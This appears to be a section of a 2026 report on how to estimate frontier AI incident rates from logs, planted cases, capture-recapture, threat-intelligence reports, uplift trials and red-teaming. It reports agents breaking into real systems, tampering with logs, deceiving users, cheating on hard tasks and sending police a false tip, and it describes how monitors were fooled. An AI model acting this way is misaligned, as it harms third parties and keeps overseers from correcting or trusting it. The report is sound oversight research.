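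The victim noticed the harm, and OpenAI worked out that its AI had caused it. If OpenAI hadn't checked its own systems, the incident might still be recorded as an ordinary break-in by unknown attackers. A less capable victim might not have noticed anything.

California officials said that the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Nobody was reported injured, so the best argument that the breach had to be reported would have relied on the deception category. That category excludes tests designed to provoke deception, and it is debatable whether OpenAI's hacking test counts as one. LawAI considers it far from clear whether the state laws required reporting the incident.

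OpenAI notified authorities in the EU about the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this notification but may not cover similar incidents in future. One reason is that the duties in Article 55 begin when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was an internal one that it never released.

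The Commission has confirmed that it received a formal incident report from OpenAI about a different case. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki and posted about 18,000 messages to each other there over two months. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it in September. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a third incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

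A reviewer who checked OpenAI's public record in June 2026 would have found no sign of the wiki takeover, although it had already happened. The takeover caused no measurable harm, so most definitions would not count it as a serious incident. But it was the kind of near miss that might have warned people about the July breach.

The AI Office later sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests covered the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's own incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarized reporting by Euronews.

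Voluntary investigations also have limits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three outside researchers found during six days at OpenAI's offices. Mission Local reported that they had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI acted appropriately given what it knew and when it knew it. Their investigation therefore provides much more evidence about what the agents did than about how quickly OpenAI would notice another incident.

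GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) proposes changes to address several of these problems. Mandatory reporting would extend to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Developers would have to preserve specified data, and governments would require more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to whoever was running it. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The policy brief also suggests a trial of legal protections for companies that report early and candidly. Its other proposals include plans to fix failures, checks that companies carry them out, and ways to share the lessons across the industry.

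Mandatory reporting of near misses would help reviewers interpret quiet periods, but it would generate a lot of reports, and somebody would have to decide which ones matter. The number of recorded incidents would probably jump, and analysts could mistake that for a rise in danger. Anyone comparing years before and after the change would have to apply the old definition of an incident to the new reports.

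### Searching a developer's own logs

Developers keep transcripts of what their models did, so they can search them for incidents that nobody outside the company noticed. Anthropic did this on a large scale in 2026, and its search shows how hard it is to know when to stop looking.

After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. It used an AI agent because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems. In each case, Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but an error in the test setup had left the connection open.

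The search had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR to review. They contained a fourth incident, unnoticed for about seven months, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged, about 2% of the total. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

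The wide search provides much better evidence than the first search, because it covered over 3,000 times as many transcripts. It could still have missed an incident if Anthropic had no transcript of it, if the transcript contained none of the signs the first stage looked for, or if Claude misjudged it in the second stage. Anthropic designed the wide search after studying the four known incidents, so finding them again doesn't show how well it would find a different kind.

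The four also don't include an incident that the UK AI Security Institute found in its own test of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic mentions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Less severe cases kept appearing. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described models that had got around access restrictions or submitted sensitive forms on real websites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited several actions, including logging in and creating accounts, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

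On July 18, an Anthropic model sent the police a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police nine days after that, on October 7. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so no homicide investigator saw it, and the police learned what had happened only from Anthropic. They called the delay unacceptable.

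Because of delays like this, the most recent part of any record is the least complete. If every incident took six months to come to light, a developer with a clean record for the past year would have evidence about only the first six months, and its upper bound on the incident rate would be twice as high as it thought. Developers can allow for this by recording both when each incident happened and when they found it, then estimating what share of incidents surfaces within one month, three months or a year. That estimate will be too optimistic if some incidents never surface. After an eleven-month gap in its bioweapon classifiers came to light, Anthropic said that other unknown problems were more likely (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

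Automated monitoring alone isn't enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Affected people need a way to reach the developer, and the developer needs to take their complaints seriously.

Logs can also be wrong. In the incidents METR listed, no agent had taken effective steps to erase evidence from its transcripts, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught them all. Redwood Research later found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to tamper with logs as part of their cheating. A developer that relies on its logs should keep copies that its models can't alter.

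Even after finding an incident, a developer may misunderstand it. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as close to operational failures because Claude kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. By September, after studying the transcripts more closely, it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased toward that belief and that the models had acted recklessly. In this report's model of the record, events that had looked like accidents were now evidence of a threat.

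### Planted test cases

The most direct way to measure detection is to plant incidents and count how many the developer's monitors and reviewers catch. A team writes realistic transcripts of serious incidents and mixes them with ordinary ones. If the monitors and reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted incidents, the estimated detection rate is 80%.

Planted cases can measure the detection rate even when no real incidents have been recorded. By the rule of three, if the detection rate is 80%, a year without recorded incidents is compatible with an average of up to about 3.8 real incidents a year (3/0.8). At a detection rate of 20%, that limit rises to 15.

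A small number of planted cases leaves a lot of doubt. If reviewers catch all k of them, the lowest plausible detection rate is the one at which a perfect score would be a 5% fluke:

d = 0.05^(1/k)

If a search catches all four planted cases, a developer can be 95% confident only that its detection rate is at least 47%. If it catches all of 20 planted cases, that lower bound rises to 86%. To show with 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least 95%, a developer would need to plant 59 cases and catch every one. Anthropic's wide search found four known incidents again. Even if those four had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with missing half of all similar incidents.

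Anthropic did something close to a planted test when it ran the first three incidents through several of its monitors. An offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the event, would have caught two of them but probably missed the one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository and 15 outside systems installed it. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in that incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as a simulation. The monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results.

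So the result depends heavily on which cases are planted. A developer that had tested this monitor on transcripts without persuasive reasoning might have concluded that it worked well. The planted cases need to include incidents with a plausible excuse for the model's behavior, and people who didn't build the monitor should write some of the cases.

Different monitors also failed on different incidents. A classifier that checks an agent's actions before they happen would have blocked 66% of the actions by Mythos 5 and 55% by Claude Opus 4.7, but only 7% by an internal research model. That model's attack looked unusually similar to a normal hacking exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow. Anthropic's newest blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behavior, but they had an advantage because Anthropic had built them to detect escapes from test environments.

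Running old transcripts through a monitor tests only the first step in reporting an incident. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of serious incidents, reviewers recognize 80% of the flagged ones, and managers report 70% of those to the regulator. The regulator then hears about only 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, of serious incidents. To measure the later steps as well, testers can plant fake incidents, but the reviewers and managers must not know which cases are planted. The testers have to reveal the test before a false report reaches the police or the public, so reporting to the regulator usually needs a separate exercise.

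### Capture-recapture

A method called capture-recapture can estimate how many incidents two searches have both missed. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then later catch another batch and see how many have marks.

Suppose that the first search finds 30 incidents, the second finds 20, and 10 appear in both. The second search found 10 of the 30 incidents that the first had found, or one-third. If it also found one-third of all incidents, there must be 60, since 20 is a third of 60. In general, the estimated total is

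N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each search found and m is the number in common. Together the two searches found 30 + 20 − 10 = 40 different incidents, so about 20 remain unseen. With numbers this small the estimate is rough. A standard approximation gives a 95% range from about 40, which would mean that nothing is missing, to about 77.

The method assumes that finding an incident in one search doesn't change its chance of turning up in the other. This assumption fails if one source copies from another. The table shows what happens when the true number of incidents is 60, the first search finds 30 and the second finds 20, but the number found by both varies.

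| Incidents in common | Estimated total | Found by either search | Estimated unseen | Actually unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 45 | 75 | 15 |
| 10 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 15 | 40 | 35 | 5 | 25 |
| 20 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

In the last row, the second source copied all 20 of its incidents from the first. The large overlap makes it look as though the first source found every incident, when it found only half. Copying makes the estimate of unseen incidents too low, and it also leaves more incidents unseen because the second source adds no new ones. The first row shows the opposite problem, which arises when two sources specialize, say in different countries. They then have few incidents in common, and the estimate is too high.

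An estimate based on the overlap between two searches can be too low even if neither search copies the other, because both tend to find the conspicuous incidents. Suppose there are 60 incidents, half conspicuous and half obscure, and each search independently finds 80% of the conspicuous ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Each search finds 27 on average, with about 19.5 in common, so the estimated total is about 37 (27 × 27 / 19.5) instead of 60.

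AI incident databases have both problems. The OECD monitor, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database all draw on the press, so all three are likely to include a widely reported case and may all miss one that no journalist covered. The Agent Incident Registry drew partly on existing incident databases. Kumar and colleagues warn that the duplicates they merged can't show how many events nobody disclosed or found.

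The formula can give too low a total when both searches miss the same kinds of incident, as Anthropic's might. The first search found three incidents, and the widest one found those three and one more. The estimated total is (3 × 4)/3 = 4, which suggests that no incidents are missing. But Anthropic designed both searches, used AI to examine the transcripts in both, and looked in both for cases in which a model could reach the internet. Both searches could therefore miss an incident that left no trace of internet access.

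A better pair of sources would detect incidents in different ways. For example, a developer could compare its transcript scans with complaints from organizations that its models had harmed. These sources aren't fully independent either, since a dramatic attack is easier to notice in both, but they are less likely to miss the same incidents than two monitors that read the same written reasoning. The Hugging Face breach would have appeared in both sources. OpenAI missed the wiki takeover, and the Philadelphia police missed the false tip.

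Unlike planted cases, capture-recapture doesn't work with an empty record, because the formula gives zero divided by zero if neither search finds anything. A developer with no recorded serious incidents can apply it to near misses and minor incidents instead, and use the result as a guide to the detection rate for serious ones. In the example with 60 incidents, the two searches together found 40, a detection rate of about 67%.

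The rate for serious incidents could be higher or lower. Deaths and large losses attract police and journalists, so people are more likely to notice the harm. But they may not connect it to an AI system, as the Zurich attack shows, and someone planning serious harm has more reason to hide the tools they use. Planting serious cases alongside minor ones would at least show whether the developer's own monitors treat them differently.

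## Finding out whether the threat was present

Even a developer that notices nearly every serious incident can't credit its safeguards for a year with few or none until it knows how much of a threat there was. It has to find out whether anyone tried to cause serious harm with the model, whether the model could have helped them, and whether the model itself was disposed to cause harm. In the formula R = A × c × (1 − s) × d, A covers attempts by people and by the model, and c is the chance that an attempt would cause serious harm without a safeguard.

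### Attackers whom developers have caught

Developers employ investigators to look for people misusing their models, and some developers publish the results as threat intelligence reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's outputs without permission.

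In several of these areas, people were clearly trying to do serious harm. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and the group went on to test-fire a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the group was asking Claude what had gone wrong. A hacking group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts.

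The five biology cases are much harder to interpret. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request to help write a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. In a third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a user's entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The other two cases involved venoms and toxins, and the classifier let most of that work through because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known biological weapons.

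Anthropic does not claim that any of these people meant to cause harm. They were working scientists, and their experiments could have led to a vaccine or a painkiller as well as a weapon. Some scientists may not know what their work is for. The Soviet Union's biological weapons program employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Someone who states a harmful aim is probably not very sophisticated, so the most capable attackers may be the hardest to recognize.

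A reviewer therefore can't determine A from the report. If all five biology cases were attempts to develop weapons, A was at least five, but if they were all legitimate research, the report contains no known attempts. A also depends on what counts as an attempt. Clymer and colleagues count only attempts by novices with little money, so they would exclude all five cases even if the scientists intended harm. A reviewer could report a range for A, such as zero to five, and count trained scientists separately from novices.

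Anthropic also published only the most notable and novel cases, which it says aren't typical. When it searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science. The five published cases show that people with relevant skills wanted to use Claude for sensitive biology, but not how many such people there were.

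Influence campaigns leave less doubt about intent. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russian operators ran a fake research center in Latin America and used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Their social media comments attracted little attention.

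These campaigns are clear evidence of attempts but weaker evidence of uplift. OpenAI said they closely resembled complex influence operations from before AI, and that AI made some of the work easier. The Russian operation recruited people in Latin America who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and those people wrote much of the center's published research themselves. The operators might have achieved much of this without ChatGPT.

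### Why blocked requests are a poor count of attackers

Real attacks are so rare that false alarms can far outnumber them among the exchanges that developers' classifiers block. Developers can count the blocked exchanges, but that number may be a poor measure of how many attacks were attempted.

Suppose 100 of a model's 100 million exchanges are malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of malicious exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It flags 95 malicious exchanges and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,050 is correct. A company that counted these flags and announced 100,000 blocked attacks would overstate the number by a factor of about 1,000.

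In principle, a developer could subtract the false alarms. If F is the number of flags, N the number of exchanges, t the share of malicious exchanges the classifier catches and f the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags, the number of malicious exchanges is

M = (F − f × N) / (t − f)

With the numbers above, this gives the correct answer of 100. But it works only if the developer knows f almost exactly. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.101% and the developer still used 0.1%, it would estimate about 1,150 malicious exchanges. If the true rate were 0.099%, the estimate would be negative. Even with a constant rate, the number of false alarms would typically vary by about 300 from one period to the next by chance, which is more than three times the number of true alarms. A rise in blocked requests could therefore mean that attackers had arrived, or that more students were asking about viruses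 before exams.

A second check helps a great deal. Suppose a slower, more careful system reviews every flag, keeps 95% of the true alarms and dismisses 99.9% of the false ones. About 90 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, which is few enough for people to investigate. But the second system has to make different mistakes from the first. If both flag every mention of a dangerous virus, the second won't dismiss the false alarms those mentions cause.

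Investigators then have to work out how many attackers the remaining exchanges represent. The blocked chikungunya request led Anthropic to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, so a single flag involved many people. In another case, counting accounts would have overstated the number of attackers. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a team in Russia that was building software for attack drones, but the team used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

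A count of blocked requests also misses attacks that the classifier doesn't recognize. It would have shown little in the toxin cases, which Anthropic considered worrying enough to publish. The classifier's 95% catch rate and the attack success rates that red-teamers measure describe how well the safeguard works, so they can't show how many people try to get past it.

### How often people attempt mass-casualty attacks

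Another way to estimate A is to look at how often people tried to cause this kind of harm before they had AI. Outside war, successful large-scale attacks with biological or chemical weapons are rare. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella and made 751 people ill. The Aum Shinrikyo sect released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001.

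These famous cases undercount serious attempts, because they leave out failed plots and less well-known attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that there is one serious attempt worldwide every five years on average. If attempts are independent, the chance of none in a given year is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. Most years would then have had no serious attempt, even long before chatbots existed.

If AI doubled that rate, the chance of a year without an attempt would still be 67%. One such year therefore favors the old rate over the doubled one by only about 1.2 to 1, and reaching 10 to 1 would take about 11.5 years without an attempt. A single developer learns even less, since only some attackers would choose its model. If one in ten did, the developer would expect one serious attempt every 50 years at the old rate.

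If a short period passes without a mass-casualty attack, a sensible first guess is that almost nobody tried, and a developer needs good evidence before it credits its safeguards instead. That guess would be wrong for hacking, fraud or propaganda, where the threat reports describe many attempts within a few months.

Historical rates are also a limited guide to the future. Some people who wanted to carry out such attacks must have given up because the weapons were too hard to make, and they might try if AI made the work easier. Each attempt could also become more likely to succeed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) usefully bases some of its warning thresholds on how often known attempts led to attacks. For chemical weapons, an 11% chance of mass casualties was enough to exceed the threshold, so even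 a threshold based on the record of determined attackers was low.

### Deterrence and displacement

Attempts can be few because a safeguard deters people. Suppose 100 people would attack using a developer's model, each with a 10% chance of causing serious harm, and the only safeguard is an identity check that deters 80 of them. The developer then sees 20 attempts, and the expected number of serious incidents falls from ten to two. If the developer concludes that the threat is small and drops the check, the other 80 may attack.

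The benefit to everyone else depends on what those 80 people do next. If they give up, the check prevents eight incidents. If they move to another company's model that gives them a 5% chance of success, they cause four incidents there, so the check prevents only four overall. If the other model is just as useful to them, the check prevents none. The first developer's record looks the same in all three cases.

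Deterrence is hard to detect because people who never open an account leave nothing in the logs. Evidence would have to come from sources such as seized messages in which plotters discuss which models to avoid. Displacement leaves more traces. In the chikungunya case, the platform's operators had built a system that redirected requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operators regained access within days. As this routing improved, Anthropic's logs would show fewer refused requests, even if the scientists were asking for just as much help.

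People can also switch between models from the same company. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked the bird flu work, so the researcher did it with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mostly clerical help with data analysis and planning, and much less uplift than a stronger model would have. The safeguards didn't stop the attempt, but they probably reduced c.

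This may also help explain why only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's report, a case of distillation, involved its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos. Their safeguards may have driven attackers to weaker models. But fewer people have access to Mythos, and attackers may have preferred cheaper models that were good enough. We can't tell which explanation is right from the lack of cases alone.

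Some attackers use several companies' models at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported an increase in such cases the year before. In April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 fake people on its dating apps, while other companies' models suggested replies and produced images. No provider could see the whole operation from its own logs, so Anthropic shared its findings with the others.

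Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a bigger gap. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the company's open-weight model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests. But if someone runs a copy on their own computer, the developer has no logs of what they ask, so no company can count the attackers who move to such a model.

Developers could test for displacement by tracking how often banned users return, how often refused users switch to a weaker model, and whether other companies see the same people. If attempts fall at one company and rise at others, the threat has probably moved. If they fall everywhere, deterrence is more plausible, although users may have moved to open-weight models.

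### Testing whether the model could have helped

If people did try, the next question is whether the model would have helped them. High scores on biology tests aren't enough to show that it would. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet nobody knew whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work.

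Uplift trials directly measure how much access to a model helps people who resemble the attackers researchers worry about. One group can use the model and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. Both attempt the same task, and judges who don't know who had the model score the results. If the researchers assign people to the groups at random, the groups should differ on average only in access to the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the phrase "uplift study" doesn't specify a study's design or exactly what the study measures.

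*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, which found little uplift. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that modeled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were trained only in safety and the use of AI, and had no human help. The models' safety classifiers were switched off, so the trial measured what the models could do without that safeguard.

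Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The result is very uncertain because so few people succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from about 0.25 to 2.6. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. A developer couldn't conclude from this result that the models were no help.

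Some results suggested that AI helped a little. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, although this difference also fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 tracked stages. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

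The effect was much larger for work at a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so some novices were not using them as effectively as they could have.

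*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, concludes from these studies that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. An attacker needs both, so a high score on the digital part doesn't mean c is high for the whole attack. If handling the physical materials stops nearly everyone, a model that greatly improves the planning may add little.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether an unreleased Amazon model helped people plan whole attacks. Their 527 participants had some education in the relevant science but were not experts. One group planned an attack with the model and another without it. A third planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. For both new and revised plans, the researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale. They balanced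 the groups by previous experience with AI but don't describe the assignment as random, which makes the comparison somewhat weaker than the one in Hong and colleagues' trial.

The experts rated the model's instructions and estimated how likely plans made with its help were to succeed. Where technical and operational experts differed, the table gives the lower average estimate.

| Type of weapon | Instructions rated expert-level | Material uplift | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Estimated chance of mass casualties |
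|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No | 11% | 11% |
| Biological | 19% | No | 7% | 2.6% |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes | 23% | 21% |
| Nuclear | 26% | No | 8% | Not assessed |

In the chemical tests, the model often gave expert-level instructions, but the plans made with it were not materially better than those made with a search engine, so expert-level answers do not necessarily provide uplift. Only the radiological plans improved enough to meet the criteria. Amazon then added safeguards against that kind of help, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

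Nobody carried out any of these plans, so the chances of success are experts' guesses. A real attacker would also have more time and could try again after a failure. But many study participants are probably more capable and less distracted than someone preparing a crime.

The choice of comparison also affects the answer. A developer could compare its new model with a rival open-weight model instead of with the internet alone. This would test what the new model adds to the AI models attackers can already use, so it would account for displacement. But the trial would need enough participants. With ten people per model, only a huge difference would be statistically significant, and finding no significant difference wouldn't mean that either model was safe.

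Uplift trials go out of date quickly. A developer could use Hong and colleagues' results to help explain why nobody used AI to make a virus in 2025, but not why nobody did so with the much stronger models of late 2026. The participants also have to resemble the people who might pose the threat. A trial with novices would be poor evidence about the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases, who already had laboratories and training and may have needed help only with analysis or an unfamiliar specialty.

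Finally, uplift on a task doesn't translate directly into more attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future version of the laboratory trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Most outbreak risk would still depend on things the trial doesn't measure, such as whether anyone wants to cause an outbreak.

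### From weak models to strong safeguards

Developers could once explain a lack of serious incidents by saying that their models were too weak to help. They have had to abandon that argument in stages for biological weapons. During 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began saying that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists, though not states, make such weapons. They now rely on classifiers and other safeguards to prevent this misuse.

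At that point, Anthropic could still give an assurance, based on its tests, that models such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. In September 2026, Anthropic said that the evidence for its current models was no longer certain and that "we cannot make that same assurance". It had therefore given recent models, most notably Claude Fable 5, stronger safeguards that restrict a wide range of biological research.

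*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WDBO, reported this under the heading "Anthropic says it can't claim its models do no harm". The heading is broader than the company's statement. Anthropic said only that tests could no longer rule out the models providing dangerous help to sophisticated users doing biological research.

As long as tests showed that a model couldn't help, c was close to zero, and the incident record would have been empty with or without safeguards. Once tests can't rule out meaningful help, c could be anywhere from very low to quite high.

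A developer therefore shouldn't add the two periods together. Suppose it has gone three years without a biological incident, and its models were demonstrably too weak to help cause one for the first two. Only the third year can provide evidence about its safeguards against biological misuse, and even then it provides little if nobody attacked. The date after which a developer could no longer show that its models were too weak differs for novices and experts, and for each kind of weapon, so one developer may need several start dates.

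Anthropic also concluded that classifiers alone can't solve the problem, because they can't reliably tell what a user intends in highly technical research. It wants to offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted. If that works, unvetted users should make fewer attempts, and the developer will again have to work out whether the threat has gone or moved elsewhere.

### Testing whether the model itself was a threat

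When the model itself causes the harm, there may be no human attacker to look for. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses the detective's categories of means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions an AI agent could take, motive is whether it might attempt them, and opportunity is whether it could succeed despite the safeguards. These correspond roughly to c, A and 1 − s in the formula for the incident record.

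METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and information about how the companies used and monitored them.

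On means, METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), the best of Anthropic's internal models did little better than chance when METR asked them to distinguish effective ways of subverting monitoring from ineffective ones. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days and $5,000 to make as much money as possible, and it made nothing in four attempts.

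The evidence on motive was more worrying. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work, or to make it look finished. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Of the incidents METR listed, 25 combined deception with going beyond what the user had allowed. In five, the deception could have fooled a user even on closer review.

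These agents were mostly trying to complete a task rather than to gain power for its own sake. But a task can be enough of a motive, since an agent that runs out of computing power halfway through a job has a reason to take some it isn't supposed to use.

METR tested whether a model would have the opportunity to misbehave by placing one of its researchers inside Anthropic for three weeks to act as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also had access to his notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models still had to reason in written language to solve hard problems, so METR thought it would be very hard for them to defeat the monitors without revealing their plans in that reasoning.

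METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a determined effort to shut it down. The models' weakness at strategy and the companies' ability to read their reasoning both help explain why there was no catastrophe. METR expected the weakness to provide substantially less protection in the coming months.

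METR also based its judgments of what the agents could do and what they might attempt partly on noteworthy absences of evidence. In particular, it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave, or to staged demonstrations of misalignment.

METR doesn't put a number on how much such an absence is worth, but the reasoning can be made explicit. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20% probability that a model has a harmful disposition. If it had one, there is a probability q that somebody would have seen it by now, and if it didn't, nobody would have seen anything. After a period in which nobody has, the probability becomes

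0.2 × (1 − q) / [0.2 × (1 − q) + 0.8]

If q is 90%, the probability falls to about 2%. If q is 50%, it falls to 11%, and if q is 10%, it falls only slightly, to 18%. The size of the drop depends on whether the model had occasions to misbehave and whether anyone was watching when it did.

METR's access to the models' reasoning and the companies' monitoring information raised q, because METR could draw on much more than published incidents. Other features of the exercise lowered q. Companies could redact information, and any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. METR also says it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

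METR's evidence was incomplete. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out an attack in January 2026, the month before METR's assessment began, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, so METR couldn't have taken it into account. The attack wouldn't have contradicted METR's finding about long-term power, since the model was attempting an exercise. But it was evidence about motive and opportunity, and it was already in Anthropic's transcripts while METR was deciding how much weight to give the absence of such evidence.

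## Using red-team results to judge how often safeguards fail

In red-teaming, people or machines try to defeat a safeguard on the developer's behalf, so the developer doesn't have to wait for a real threat. The developer knows who attacked, how many times and for how long, and can check every result. In the formula R = A × c × (1 − s) × d, the developer chooses A and can bring d close to one, which makes it much easier to measure how often the safeguard fails.

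### Success rates, effort and universal jailbreaks

The attack success rate, the share of red-team attempts that get past a safeguard, depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Suppose 20 testers send 500 requests each, and two testers each get through once. The success rate is 0.02% per request but 10% per tester. Both figures are correct, but a developer that wants to look safe will prefer to report the per-request rate.

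Effort to first success is often more useful, because it shows how long an attacker would have to keep trying. If 100 testers spend 20 hours each and find two ways through, they find one per 1,000 hours on average, and an attacker with 100 hours would have about a 10% chance of finding one. But if the same tester found both, the average is misleading, because most attackers would fail and anyone as good as that tester would probably succeed within days. Developers should publish results for individual testers as well as the total.

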